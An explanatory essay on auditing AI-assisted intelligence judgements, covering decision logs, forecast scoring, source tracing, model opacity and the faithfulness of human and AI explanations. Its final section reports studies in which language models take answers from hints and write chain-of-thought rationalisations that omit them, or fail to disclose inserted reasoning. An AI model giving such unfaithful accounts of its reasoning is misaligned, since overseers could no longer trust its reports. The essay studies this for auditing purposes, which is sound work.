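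Daniel Suitor is an engineer at Legion Intelligence, which helps agencies adopt AI. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, he wants every assessment to include a record of what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. It would also include the customer's original question, the limits of each source, the evidence for and against the judgement, and any earlier judgements on the subject. Suitor has a commercial interest in such systems, but the idea is sound. An auditor could see, for example, that an analyst had accepted all 400 of the weights a program suggested, which finished reports don't show.

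### From the search to the score

The Norvia judgement from the first section can show how the narrow version would work. The details below are invented because the practitioners describe the principle but do not specify an exact format.

1. *Query.* The analyst searches for "Veda shipyard". The software saves the search terms, the time, the database and the full list of results, including the report on the ferry contract that the analyst sets aside.
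2. *Source identifiers.* Every report has a permanent number, and so does the source behind it. Two reports from the same contractor therefore share a source number, and nobody can mistake them for independent confirmation.
3. *Extraction.* The software copies the relevant passage, which says that managers have asked for permission to hire welders, and stores its place in the report.
4. *Weights.* The analyst records how reliable the source is, how credible the information is and how far it should move the judgement.
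5. *Judgement.* The analyst enters a probability that Norvia will resume building warships within six months. The software adds the date and locks the entry.
6. *Scoring.* Six months later someone records whether building has resumed, and the software compares the outcome with the locked entry.

An analyst can express the weight of a piece of evidence as a number. Suppose the analyst starts with a 30 per cent chance that Norvia will resume building, or odds of 3 to 7. The analyst thinks new cranes are three times as likely to appear if the navy is about to build warships as if it is not, and that the contractor's report is twice as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the analyst can multiply the odds by both numbers. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 to 7, or 18 to 7, which is a probability of 72 per cent.

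A reviewer can now disagree with one number at a time. If the reviewer thinks the ferry contract is half as likely when the navy plans warships, the odds fall to 9 to 7 and the probability to 56 per cent, barely inside Directive 203's range for "likely". Leaving out the contractor's report happens to give the same 56 per cent. Removing a source is a quick way to check how much the estimate depends on it, but this tests only the weights the analyst wrote down.

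An auditor could find much of what they need in such a record. The saved search shows what the analyst consulted and left out, and the extracted passage would have exposed the mistake about the welders. The record is less useful for finding hidden assumptions. The analyst's view of the cranes depends on whether Norvia might want them for ferries, but the record contains only the number three. An analyst who had already settled on "probably" could also choose weights that produce it.

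For the scoring step, the practitioners suggest the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is (*p* − *o*)², and lower scores are better. The 72 per cent forecast scores about 0.08 if Norvia resumes building and 0.52 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

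The score also rewards honesty. An analyst who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* should expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

This works only if nobody can change the forecast afterwards, so the practitioners insist on preserving each judgement as the analyst made it. Interviews years later, like those after the Iraq war, are more vulnerable to hindsight.

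They write that recording judgements does not make analysts more accurate, but lets people measure accuracy and trace a mistake to a particular weight. Their claim that accuracy becomes measurable "for the first time in history" goes too far, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting projects, which they cite, had already scored large numbers of dated predictions.

An auditor also learns very little from one score, because an event correctly forecast at 72 per cent still fails to happen 28 times in 100. An agency would need many scored judgements to show that an analyst gives too much weight to contractors, and many judgements never turn out clearly right or wrong. For example, if a warning leads a government to act and the event then doesn't happen, the warning may still have been right.

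### Questioning an algorithm

The broad version has support from outside the intelligence field. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect. They began with human decisions, which are hard for a court to examine. An employer who turns down a woman may say that she lacked experience, but the court has no direct way to tell whether that was the reason, and the employer may not know either.

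Now suppose the employer uses software to rank applicants. Kleinberg and his colleagues distinguish two programs. A training program uses past cases to produce a screening program, which scores new applicants. Before training starts, someone has to decide which outcome to predict (sales, perhaps, or years in the job), which past cases to use and which facts about an applicant the program may consider. An investigator can examine each of these choices if the employer recorded it. The investigator can also run the screening program on thousands of applications that differ in one detail and compare the scores, which nobody can do with an employer's mind.

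On this argument, investigators can learn how the screening program behaves from the experiments, without having to understand it by reading its code. This works only if rules make companies keep the data and the programs and let investigators use them.

An intelligence agency that kept its systems in this way could run similar experiments, but it would have less to compare the results with. A large employer has thousands of applicants and eventually finds out how its recruits performed, whereas Norvia has only one shipyard with two new cranes. An auditor could alter a report and see how far the forecast moved, but would have few similar cases for judging whether it should have moved that far. The auditor also could not test every way the input might vary, because a language model reads ordinary prose, while the programs that Kleinberg and his colleagues mainly discuss turn a defined set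 of facts into a score.

### SABLE SPEAR

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried something close to the broad version before language models came into wide use. In a project called SABLE SPEAR, it looked for networks that sold illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. Craig Dudley, a DIA division chief, described the project in *Lessons from SABLE SPEAR* (2021), an article for the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*.

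Brian Drake, who led a team of analysts working on fentanyl, proposed hiring a small Silicon Valley company that had used AI to model political stability from historical data. The DIA asked the company to identify the networks distributing fentanyl. The analysts described patterns they knew of and suggested useful data, but the company otherwise had to rely on open sources and its own research. To make auditing possible, the agency told the company to "show its work" to the standard analysts must meet when they cite evidence in finished intelligence.

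Four months later the company presented its first results. It had identified twice as many companies engaged in illicit activity as the DIA's own analysts had, five times as many people and ten times as many illicit activities. It also handed over the evidence behind the links it had drawn, so that the analysts could check them.

The software had wrongly marked some of the entities as illicit. The analysts reported these false positives, and their feedback made it possible to correct the part of the method that had caused them. This is the article's best evidence for the broad version, because a corrected rule applies to every later case. Correcting a human analyst affects only that person, who may make the same mistake again.

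However, Dudley does not say how many false positives there were, so the large increases are hard to interpret. They compare the company's results with those of a team of analysts, not with the true number of traffickers, which nobody knew. The evidence behind a link helps a reviewer catch a wrong accusation, but it doesn't reveal traffickers the software missed. Dudley was also judging his own project. Drake had brought him the proposal, and Dudley accepted an agency award on the team's behalf in December 2019.

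The project then gave each seller a score called a criminality index. Someone who posted 30 advertisements scored higher than someone who posted four, and the score rose further if the seller appeared to break several kinds of law, for example by offering cocaine and forged documents as well as fentanyl. An auditor can understand these factors and dispute them, for example by objecting that a careful wholesaler who never advertises might score lower than a street dealer who advertises often. That objection matters because the team meant to use the scores to choose people for "validation and arrest" without extensive investigation first.

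Other parts of the method were harder to inspect. Dudley was most impressed that the software found relevant variables his analysts would probably never have thought of. A reviewer can check that an advertisement exists and offers fentanyl for sale, but would find it harder to check whether an unfamiliar pattern across several datasets identifies a criminal. The article gives no example of such a pattern.

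Dudley notes that open-source data can also disappear suddenly, and gives this as a reason to analyse it where it is instead of moving it slowly onto classified systems. This is also a reason to save a copy of each page with the log, because an auditor can't check the analysis against an advertisement that has been deleted.

Dudley later described the experience less enthusiastically. In *The Prevailing Narratives About Open-Source Intelligence Are Misguided*, written for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, Dudley and Clopper (2023) called the experiment "largely a punitive journey". They blamed a basic conflict with how the agencies thought about open sources, and did not say that the software had failed.

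### Tracing a fabricated source

The 2021 article also claims that software can trace the evidence behind an assessment and present it in whatever form each user needs, such as a charge sheet for a court or endnotes for a policymaker. The links between evidence and assessment would also let an agency start from a bad source and find every statement that relies on it. After the Iraq war, the agencies had no electronic way to do this.

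Suppose a human source, whom the system calls Source 31, has supplied four reports on the Norvian navy. Analysts have used them in five assessments, labelled A to E. Then the service that runs the source concludes that he invented everything, and an officer enters a fabrication notice against his number. One query asks for every statement that depends on Source 31, either directly or through another assessment:

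| Report | Subject | Statements that cite the report | Statements that rely on it through another assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiring at the yard | 4, in A and B | 3, in E, which cites A |
| 2 | Steel deliveries | 2, in A | None |
| 3 | Engine orders | 2, in C | None |
| 4 | The naval budget | 1, in D | None |

The query returns twelve statements. Nine cite the reports directly, so a reader with enough time could find them through the endnotes. The other three, in assessment E, are more dangerous because their endnotes cite only assessment A, and a reader would have no reason to connect them with a discredited source. Layered citations hide a weak source in this way, but software can follow the second link as easily as the first.

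The list shows an auditor where to look, but people still have to decide what to do. A statement about new construction may still hold without the source if satellite images also support it. The seven statements that depend on the report about hiring may be worthless. Someone must also notify the officials who have already read the assessments.

The query fails if nobody attaches the notice to Source 31's number. Doubts about the source may go no further than a conversation over lunch, as one warning about Curveball did, or an officer may file the notice as a separate document. The system would then show no problem with any of the twelve statements. That could be worse than having no system, because the empty result might reassure a manager.

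It also fails if someone breaks a link, for example by copying a sentence from assessment E into a briefing slide without its source number. If a colleague later uses the slide to write assessment F, the query will still return twelve statements and miss the thirteenth, along with anything analysts base on it.

Suitor describes a similar break at an earlier stage. When an analyst pastes the body of a report into an AI tool, the tool receives only that text, which may leave out the source's known limitations. He points out that the analyst knows what the tool did not receive, but the reviewer who gets the summary does not. A fluent summary does not show that anything is missing, and neither does the log if the analyst pasted the text outside the logged system.

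## The case that learned models add an opacity logs cannot remove

Critics of machine-assisted analysis argue that even if an agency closed all these gaps and its log missed nothing, an auditor still could not explain some judgements. They point to the model's training text, the software that ranks documents, the calculations inside the model, and the model's influence on how an analyst thinks about a question.

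### Knowledge from training

Suppose an AI system reads the two reports on the Veda shipyard and drafts a paragraph that treats new cranes as strong evidence of warships. Neither report covers how often navies install cranes before they build. The model may have learned to associate cranes with warships from thousands of books and web pages during training. An analyst cannot write an endnote for that association, because there is no single document to cite. There is perhaps also no sentence to attach the note to, since the association affects only how much weight the model gives the cranes.

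*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's weights do not link back to its training data, so there is no index of what the model learned from which document. Training datasets are also vast. FineWeb, a public dataset the paper describes, contains up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Major developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot search it.

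There is an exact way to measure how much one document, *d*, contributed to an answer, *y*. The developer trains the model again without the document and compares the two models:

influence of *d* = P(*y* | all training data) − P(*y* | all training data except *d*)

One way to measure a document's influence on a model's answer is to retrain the model without that document and compare the answers. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this infeasible for large language models, because each document tested would need another training run. The method can also understate the influence of claims that appear in many places. If forty web pages repeat a false story about Norvia's navy, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even if the forty together determine the answer. Testing every combination of the forty pages would take more than a trillion training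 runs.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For each piece of text, the software calculates a gradient, a list of how much a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on that text. If the gradients for a training document and the answer point in similar directions, the document probably made the answer more likely. The original method also needs a table with a row and a column for every weight. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, the table would have about 4.5 × 10²³ entries, so researchers use approximations.

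The theory behind influence functions assumes that training has reduced the model's error on its training data as far as possible, which Pang and colleagues say is often untrue of language models. The auditor therefore gets a ranked list of probable influences, which is much weaker evidence than a citation. Developers can trace documents more reliably if they insert detectable markers in them before training, but an agency that buys a finished model cannot do this.

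The problem is most serious when someone has planted false information. If Source 31 had also told his invented story to newspapers, and a developer had trained a model on their articles, a query for statements that depend on him would miss those that do so through the model's training, and withdrawing his reports would not change the model's weights.

### Documents nobody sees

Many retrieval systems use another learned model, which turns each document into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts this model so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software also turns the query into a list, scores every document by how closely its list matches the query's, and passes on the highest-scoring documents. A common score is cosine similarity, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), where *q* and *d* are the lists for the query and the document, treated as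 vectors. It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

Suppose the archive holds 200,000 reports and the system reads the eight it ranks highest. The report on the ferry contract ranks twenty-third, with a score of 0.61, while the eighth report scores 0.64. A good log would save the whole ranking, so an auditor who suspected that Norvia was building ferries could find the report. Without that suspicion, the auditor would see eight relevant reports and have little reason to read further.

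The auditor can also learn very little from the score. If a keyword search missed the report because the report used the yard's old name, the auditor could see which word didn't match. A score of 0.61 combines hundreds of small products, and the numbers in the lists usually have no meaning on their own that a person could check.

A learned ranking model can also cause analysts across an agency to miss the same documents. If it gives low scores to reports written in Norvian, everyone who uses it will tend to miss them. Analysts who run their own searches also miss documents, but they may miss different ones, so a colleague has a chance to notice the omission.

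### Calculations without steps

When an analyst records that the cranes make new warships three times as likely, a reviewer can dispute the number three. A language model has no comparable entry, because none of its weights stands for cranes. With enough time, an auditor could check every multiplication behind the Norvia paragraph, but this would show only that the computer did the arithmetic correctly.

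The sociologist Jenna Burrell illustrated the difficulty in 2016 with a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits. (Language models are much larger neural networks.) A person might identify an 8 by its two loops, but the network had not divided the task into parts that people would recognise, such as finding loops and lines.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh give a hypothetical example. A program for recognising pictures takes 1,200 numbers, each describing the colour of one dot, and combines some of them into this quantity:

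*x*₁⁷ × (1 / *x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅

A program's answer about whether a picture shows a dog might depend largely on a quantity that has an exact value for every picture but doesn't correspond to anything people have a word for, such as an ear or a tail. An auditor might find that turning one dot blue reverses the answer for one picture, but the same change might make no difference to the next.

A language model can also write out reasons in ordinary English, and a log can save them. But the model produces these reasons by the same kind of calculation as its judgement, so saving them does not show that they describe how it reached that judgement. Researchers have worked out what some internal parts of language models do, but they are far from fully explaining how a model reaches a judgement.

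### Framing before the first draft

Debora Pfaff, an associate professor at the US National Intelligence University, is concerned with what happens before an analyst writes anything down. In a June 2026 note for *Studies in Intelligence*, she called generative AI a "co-author of analytic reasoning". She draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking takes place across people, tools and surroundings as well as in individual minds. A colleague who suggests three ways to look at a problem affects the conclusion without proposing one. A language model can do the same, and analysts across an agency may consult it at every stage of their work.

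Suppose the Norvia analyst asks a chat program what might explain new cranes at a naval shipyard. It suggests new warships, repairs to old ones and an export order. The analyst thinks about the question over the weekend, then writes the paragraph without the program. The log contains the question and the three suggestions. Because the analyst copied none of the program's words, comparing the texts would suggest that AI contributed nothing. But the analyst never considered ferries, which were missing from the program's list.

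The analyst might have overlooked ferries even without the list, but the auditor has no record of what the analyst would have thought in that case. Pfaff asks, "How do we audit AI's influence?" and says that current policy and tradecraft provide no answer.

She recommends that agencies separate AI contributions from human ones, describe the prompts, keep audit logs and review cases where AI led to a mistake. Labels would work well for sentences a model drafted but would miss the kind of influence she describes. Her advice to use several models alongside human judgement might help more, since another model's output might include ferries.

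Pfaff also says that AI "cannot think", and partly supports this with language models' answers to questions about themselves. That is weak evidence, but her argument about framing doesn't depend on the claim, because even a printed checklist, which can't think, can narrow what an analyst considers.

In March 2024, a former defence intelligence officer had called AI applications "brittle, untested, and untrustworthy" in the same journal. He cited research in which people absorbed an AI system's biases and kept them after they stopped using it. If this happens to analysts, a chat with an AI system on Monday could affect an assessment that an analyst writes without AI on Thursday, and an auditor would have little reason to connect the two.

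He also argued that much of an expert's knowledge is tacit, quoting the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", and saw this as a reason to value human analysts over machines. But it is also a reason to expect human judgements to be hard to audit.

### Opaque models inside secret agencies

Secrecy makes the auditor's work harder still. In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) describes the AI model as one black box inside another, the secrecy of national security agencies. Outsiders cannot see into the agencies, and the officials inside them may not understand the model. Deeks, a law professor who was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021–22, devotes much of the book to how this affects the people who are supposed to oversee the agencies.

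In a book review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) writes that government lawyers will struggle to trace what data went into a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know whether officials used AI to produce a key intelligence report, and so may not know what to investigate. Companies may also describe their training data carelessly or untruthfully, or refuse to share it.

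Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk AI systems in national security and require reports to Congress, similar to those on covert action. Patel supports more reporting but doubts that the covert-action approach suits AI. A covert action is a separate event that officials can report, whereas an AI system may run all day and produce many results. She also asks whether members of Congress and their staff have the expertise to evaluate the reports.

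Laws can at least partly lift the secrecy around intelligence work. Patel points out that Congress has required officials to consider releasing important opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, and the published opinions have helped the public understand how some surveillance programmes work. Similar rules could reveal when an agency had used AI, but they would not make the model's calculations understandable, even to an auditor with full clearance.

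### How much of the opacity is irreducible

Opacity is irreducible if it would remain even with full access to a system's code, weights and records. Burrell's work helps to separate this from more ordinary obstacles. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, summarises her argument, people often confuse three sources of opacity:

- *Secrecy.* The owner deliberately conceals how the system works.
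- *Lack of expertise.* Only people with technical knowledge can understand the system.
- *Mismatch.* The system processes information in ways that do not correspond to how people understand the world.

Access deals with secrecy, and an agency can hire experts. Only the mismatch could be irreducible.

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who studied computer simulation, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know every element of it that is relevant to what they could know about it. He called the process essentially opaque if nobody with that person's abilities could ever know all those elements.

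A language model's calculations seem to meet even the stricter definition. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 70 billion multiplications for each token it writes, and a person checking one multiplication every second would need about 2,200 years to check a single token. But whether the definition applies depends on which elements are relevant. An auditor can run a source-removal test without following any of the multiplications, although the test would not show why a report mattered.

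The critics' four objections look different after this distinction:

| Source of opacity | What access or effort could reveal | What might remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which documents the developer used, and which passages resemble the answer | How much each document contributed |
| Learned ranking | The full ranking, and documents that a second search method finds | Why one document scored higher than another |
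| The model's calculations | Every number, and how the answer changes when the inputs change | A short, faithful account in human terms |
| Framing | Every question and suggestion on the analyst's screen | What the analyst would have thought otherwise |

The first column of findings covers much of what an auditor would want, and an agency could get much of that by paying for time, storage and access. Cost also explains some of the rest. A developer with enormous resources could retrain a model to measure a document's influence, so that obstacle is practical, but it still hinders an auditor with a deadline.

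The best case for opacity that cannot be removed comes from the model's calculations. Someone can have every weight and every intermediate number and still lack an explanation short enough to understand. Some judgements may have no such explanation. But nobody has shown this for language models in general, and future research might find better ways to describe what they do.

When a model's suggestions frame an analyst's thinking, most of what remains unknown is in the analyst's mind. A newspaper article or a persuasive colleague can also influence an analyst in ways that nobody can measure afterwards. The software saves its suggestions, whereas a colleague's remark in a corridor usually goes unrecorded. An agency could estimate the average effect by showing a model's suggestions to a randomly chosen half of a group of analysts, but the experiment would not reveal what a particular analyst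 would have written about Norvia without them.

### Whether machines face a stricter standard

Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

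Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that holding algorithms to a stricter standard of transparency than people is usually unjustified. A judge may list the factors behind a sentence, but nobody, including the judge, can see how the judge's mind weighed them. People also invent reasons after they have decided. We still accept their explanations without requiring evidence of what happened in their brains.

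Zerilli and colleagues base their standard on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains behaviour through beliefs and desires. We can explain why Mary stays at home on Saturday by saying that she is saving for a house, without describing her brain cells. Dennett contrasts this with the "design stance", which explains how a thing's parts work together. Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm should give explanations like the one about Mary, such as how strongly each factor counted or what would have changed the result. For example, a driver might learn from an insurer's program that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had driven less at night.

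Zerilli and colleagues still want audits, and they think an audit should be stricter when more is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They would accept a higher standard for machines if AI became much more accurate and less biased than people.

Günther and Kasirzadeh give two arguments for a double standard, one of which concerns control over design. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led the plane's software to push its nose down. An explanation at Mary's level would be that the software "believed" the nose was too high. This omits the important fact that the designers let the software rely on one sensor. People can inspect and change software much more easily than a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this gives people a greater responsibility to do so.

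For their other argument, they return to the program that recognises dogs. If the quantity that determines its decision matches no human concept, nobody can truthfully describe that decision in terms of beliefs. An approximate explanation may be easy to understand, but it could misrepresent the calculation. In such cases, they say, people must examine the program's design.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but argues that the machines' hidden processes may still produce errors that nobody has learned to expect. Human minds developed slowly and tend to fail in familiar ways, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ from one another.

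Another philosopher objects that giving reasons affects how people behave later. An analyst who has told colleagues that a forecast depends on the naval budget has an incentive to revise the forecast when the budget falls. On this view, AI explanation systems do not bring later behaviour into line with stated reasons in the same way, so a human explanation can be a better guide to future decisions even if it began as a rationalisation.

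### Applying the debate to intelligence

Zerilli and colleagues' argument depends on two premises, that machines are at least as transparent as people and that the kind of reasons people normally give is good enough. The Iraq reviews partly support the first premise, since the analysts' written reasons did not reveal their worst-case assumptions. But the reviewers could also interview people, so the organisation was more transparent than any one analyst's explanation would suggest.

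Zerilli and colleagues reply that it is unfair to compare a single machine with a group of people. This is reasonable if the machine replaces one analyst and the rest of the team remains. An auditor could still interview the other analysts, but they would know less about any step they had left to the machine.

The second premise is harder to defend for intelligence. Zerilli and colleagues discuss practical reasoning, which justifies actions, and distinguish it from reasoning that justifies beliefs. A driver who wants cheaper insurance can use an explanation that tells her what to change. An official reading about Norvia needs to know whether the evidence makes new warships probable, and a plausible sentence about cranes doesn't establish that. Directive 203 already requires human analysts to explain their sources, assumptions and uncertainty, so holding AI to a demanding standard would not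 necessarily be a double standard.

Hill's argument also needs some adjustment, because similar minds do not guarantee safe judgements. In 2002, US analysts shared an assumption about Iraq that turned out to be false. Later reviewers learned from that failure what to look for in human work. But if an agency replaces its language model every few months, lessons about the old model's errors may not apply to the new one.

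Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument about control holds for the parts of a system that an agency can inspect and change, such as its prompts, its archive and usually its retrieval software. It is much weaker for a commercial model whose developer keeps the weights and training data secret. The agency can demand access before it signs the contract, but after that an auditor can inspect only what the contract allows.

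## Whether stated reasons show what produced a judgement

The dispute about double standards is partly empirical. If people's explanations of their own judgements are no more faithful than a language model's, an auditor has little reason to accept an analyst's explanation and reject a model's. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested both in much the same way, by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

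In the Norvia case, a researcher could give last year's forecast to a randomly chosen half of a large group of analysts and withhold it from the rest. If the analysts who saw the forecast wrote "probably" much more often, it almost certainly influenced some of them. If none of them named the forecast among their reasons, some of their explanations were unfaithful.

### How people explain their choices

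*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

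In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things such as a detergent. One pair, "ocean" and "moon", hinted at the brand Tide. Eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the answers they hinted at, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. About a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, but only after the researchers suggested it.

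The researchers could not tell which students a pair had influenced, because some would have said "Tide" anyway. They estimated the number by subtraction and compared it with the number who reported an influence:

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence / (students who gave the word after seeing the pair − students expected to give it without the pair)

Suppose eight students say "Tide" after seeing the pair and four would have said it anyway. The pair influenced about four students, so if six report an influence, the ratio of reported to actual influence is 150 per cent. The real ratios ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. For some words, no students reported the pair's influence, while for others, more reported it than had probably experienced it.

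People also credit things that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had increased the impact. An analyst could likewise sincerely call a report decisive when the judgement would have been the same without it.

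Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain a judgement by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave participants a long job application and varied five details in it, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. A separate group, the observers, guessed how such details would affect someone without seeing the application.

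The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

| Rating | Participants' explanations and the real effects | Participants' explanations and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants explained their intelligence ratings very accurately, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Most people know that good academic results suggest intelligence. For the other ratings, the participants' explanations still resembled the observers' guesses but had little to do with what had actually influenced the ratings.

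Before reading the Norvia analyst's explanation, an auditor could make the same comparison by asking a colleague to guess it. If the colleague also says "the new cranes", the explanation may well be right, but it adds little evidence about what happened in the analyst's mind.

### Defending a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to identify stated reasons that could not be true. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, for some pairs, asked for reasons. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

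The participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when swaps they mentioned in a later interview are included. Swaps between faces that looked very different were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed somewhat more swaps, but still missed most of them.

Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some participants cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. A few described the original face, praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. So an explanation can partly reflect the real choice, but an auditor can't tell from its confidence whether it does. The researchers called the effect choice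 blindness, and *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented it as a way to address the questions Nisbett and Wilson had raised.

Similarly, if a manager changes "might" to "will probably" and an auditor asks about the wording a year later, the analyst may defend it in good faith with reasons that played no part in choosing it.

### Whether analysts are different

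The shoppers and students had no training in these judgements and little at stake, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to experts. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They acknowledged that some people might have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies did not rule out that people can sometimes explain themselves accurately.

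Their article does include evidence from studies of professionals, in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores and stockbrokers assessed shares from indicators such as growth potential. The participants said how much weight they gave each factor, and the researchers compared these stated weights with weights calculated statistically from the judgements. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed these studies in 1971 and found serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison.

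Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost all the studies found some agreement, which they attributed to training. A clinician learns that a high score on a particular scale suggests severe illness, follows the rule and can later repeat it. They proposed testing whether experts know anything beyond such rules by asking for their weights before they see any cases, or by asking what weights an average colleague would use. If those answers predict an expert's judgements as well as the expert's own account of the cases does, that account adds no information.

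Intelligence analysts learn rules too. By this reasoning, an analyst who says he gave a source less weight because of its poor access is more likely to be right than one who says that reluctance to reverse last year's forecast had no effect, since no tradecraft standard covers how much such reluctance should count. But training also gives analysts respectable reasons to cite for judgements that had other causes. None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts, so it is unknown whether training makes their stated reasons more accurate overall.

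People do know some things about their own work that an outsider does not, such as what they paid attention to and what they were trying to do. This may be why analysts could tell the WMD Commission that they had leaned towards worst-case assumptions about Iraq. An auditor may learn more by asking an analyst "Which report did you read first?" or "What did your manager tell you to look for?" than by asking why the cranes were convincing.

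Those questions work best soon after the event. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high school students' views on busing pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups that each included a well-prepared student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against everyone else. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. On average, they then recalled having opposed it from the start, even though they knew the researchers had their original answers. A dated note written before a judgement changed is therefore better evidence than a later interview. This supports the practitioners who want to record analysts' judgements as they form.

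### How models explain their answers

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers train some, called reasoning models, to do so at length. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's chain of thought does not always show how it reached its answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises their work as showing that models took answers from superficial cues in the prompt and then rationalised them in the chain of thought.

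The test resembles the one with the word pairs. Researchers put a question to a model with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. They keep the cases in which the hint changes the answer and calculate

disclosure rate = explanations that mention the hint / answers that the hint changed

According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier researchers ran this test on three reasoning models, using hints about the user's opinion, and found them substantially more faithful than ordinary models. They tried only that kind of hint, on one set of exam questions.

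Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports tests for contradictions in models' answers to standard questions, with no hints added. For example, researchers might ask a model whether the Veda shipyard is older than Norvia's southern yard, then ask in a separate conversation whether the southern yard is older than Veda. If the model answers "yes" both times and gives a different argument for each, something other than those arguments must be affecting the answers, perhaps a tendency to say "yes". Reasoning models did better than other models on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

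An auditor who looks for contradictions doesn't need to guess the hidden influence in advance. However, a model's stated reasons may be unfaithful even when its answers are consistent. A model that always favours naval explanations for new cranes could answer consistently without ever mentioning that bias.

### When the reasoning changes the answer

A chain of thought might be unfaithful because the model barely uses it. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases the answer did not depend on every step the model had written.

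More recent models can depend heavily on the reasoning they write. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting extra reasoning reliably changed the models' answers. The Qwen models followed the insertions almost every time, whether they were plausible or so extreme that they were obviously wrong for the task, while DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted the plausible ones.

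The researchers then asked the models about the changed answers. Most disclosed plausible insertions only some of the time and almost never mentioned extreme ones. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible insertions more often, but even in a comparison where its disclosure rate for extreme ones was relatively high, that rate was 17.9 per cent.

A saved chain of thought is therefore more useful to an auditor than an explanation the model writes afterwards. The chain contained the text that changed the answer, and the later explanation usually left it out. If an analyst asks a chat program on Thursday why it wrote "probably" on Monday, the reply is newly generated text, so the auditor should still ask to see Monday's reasoning.

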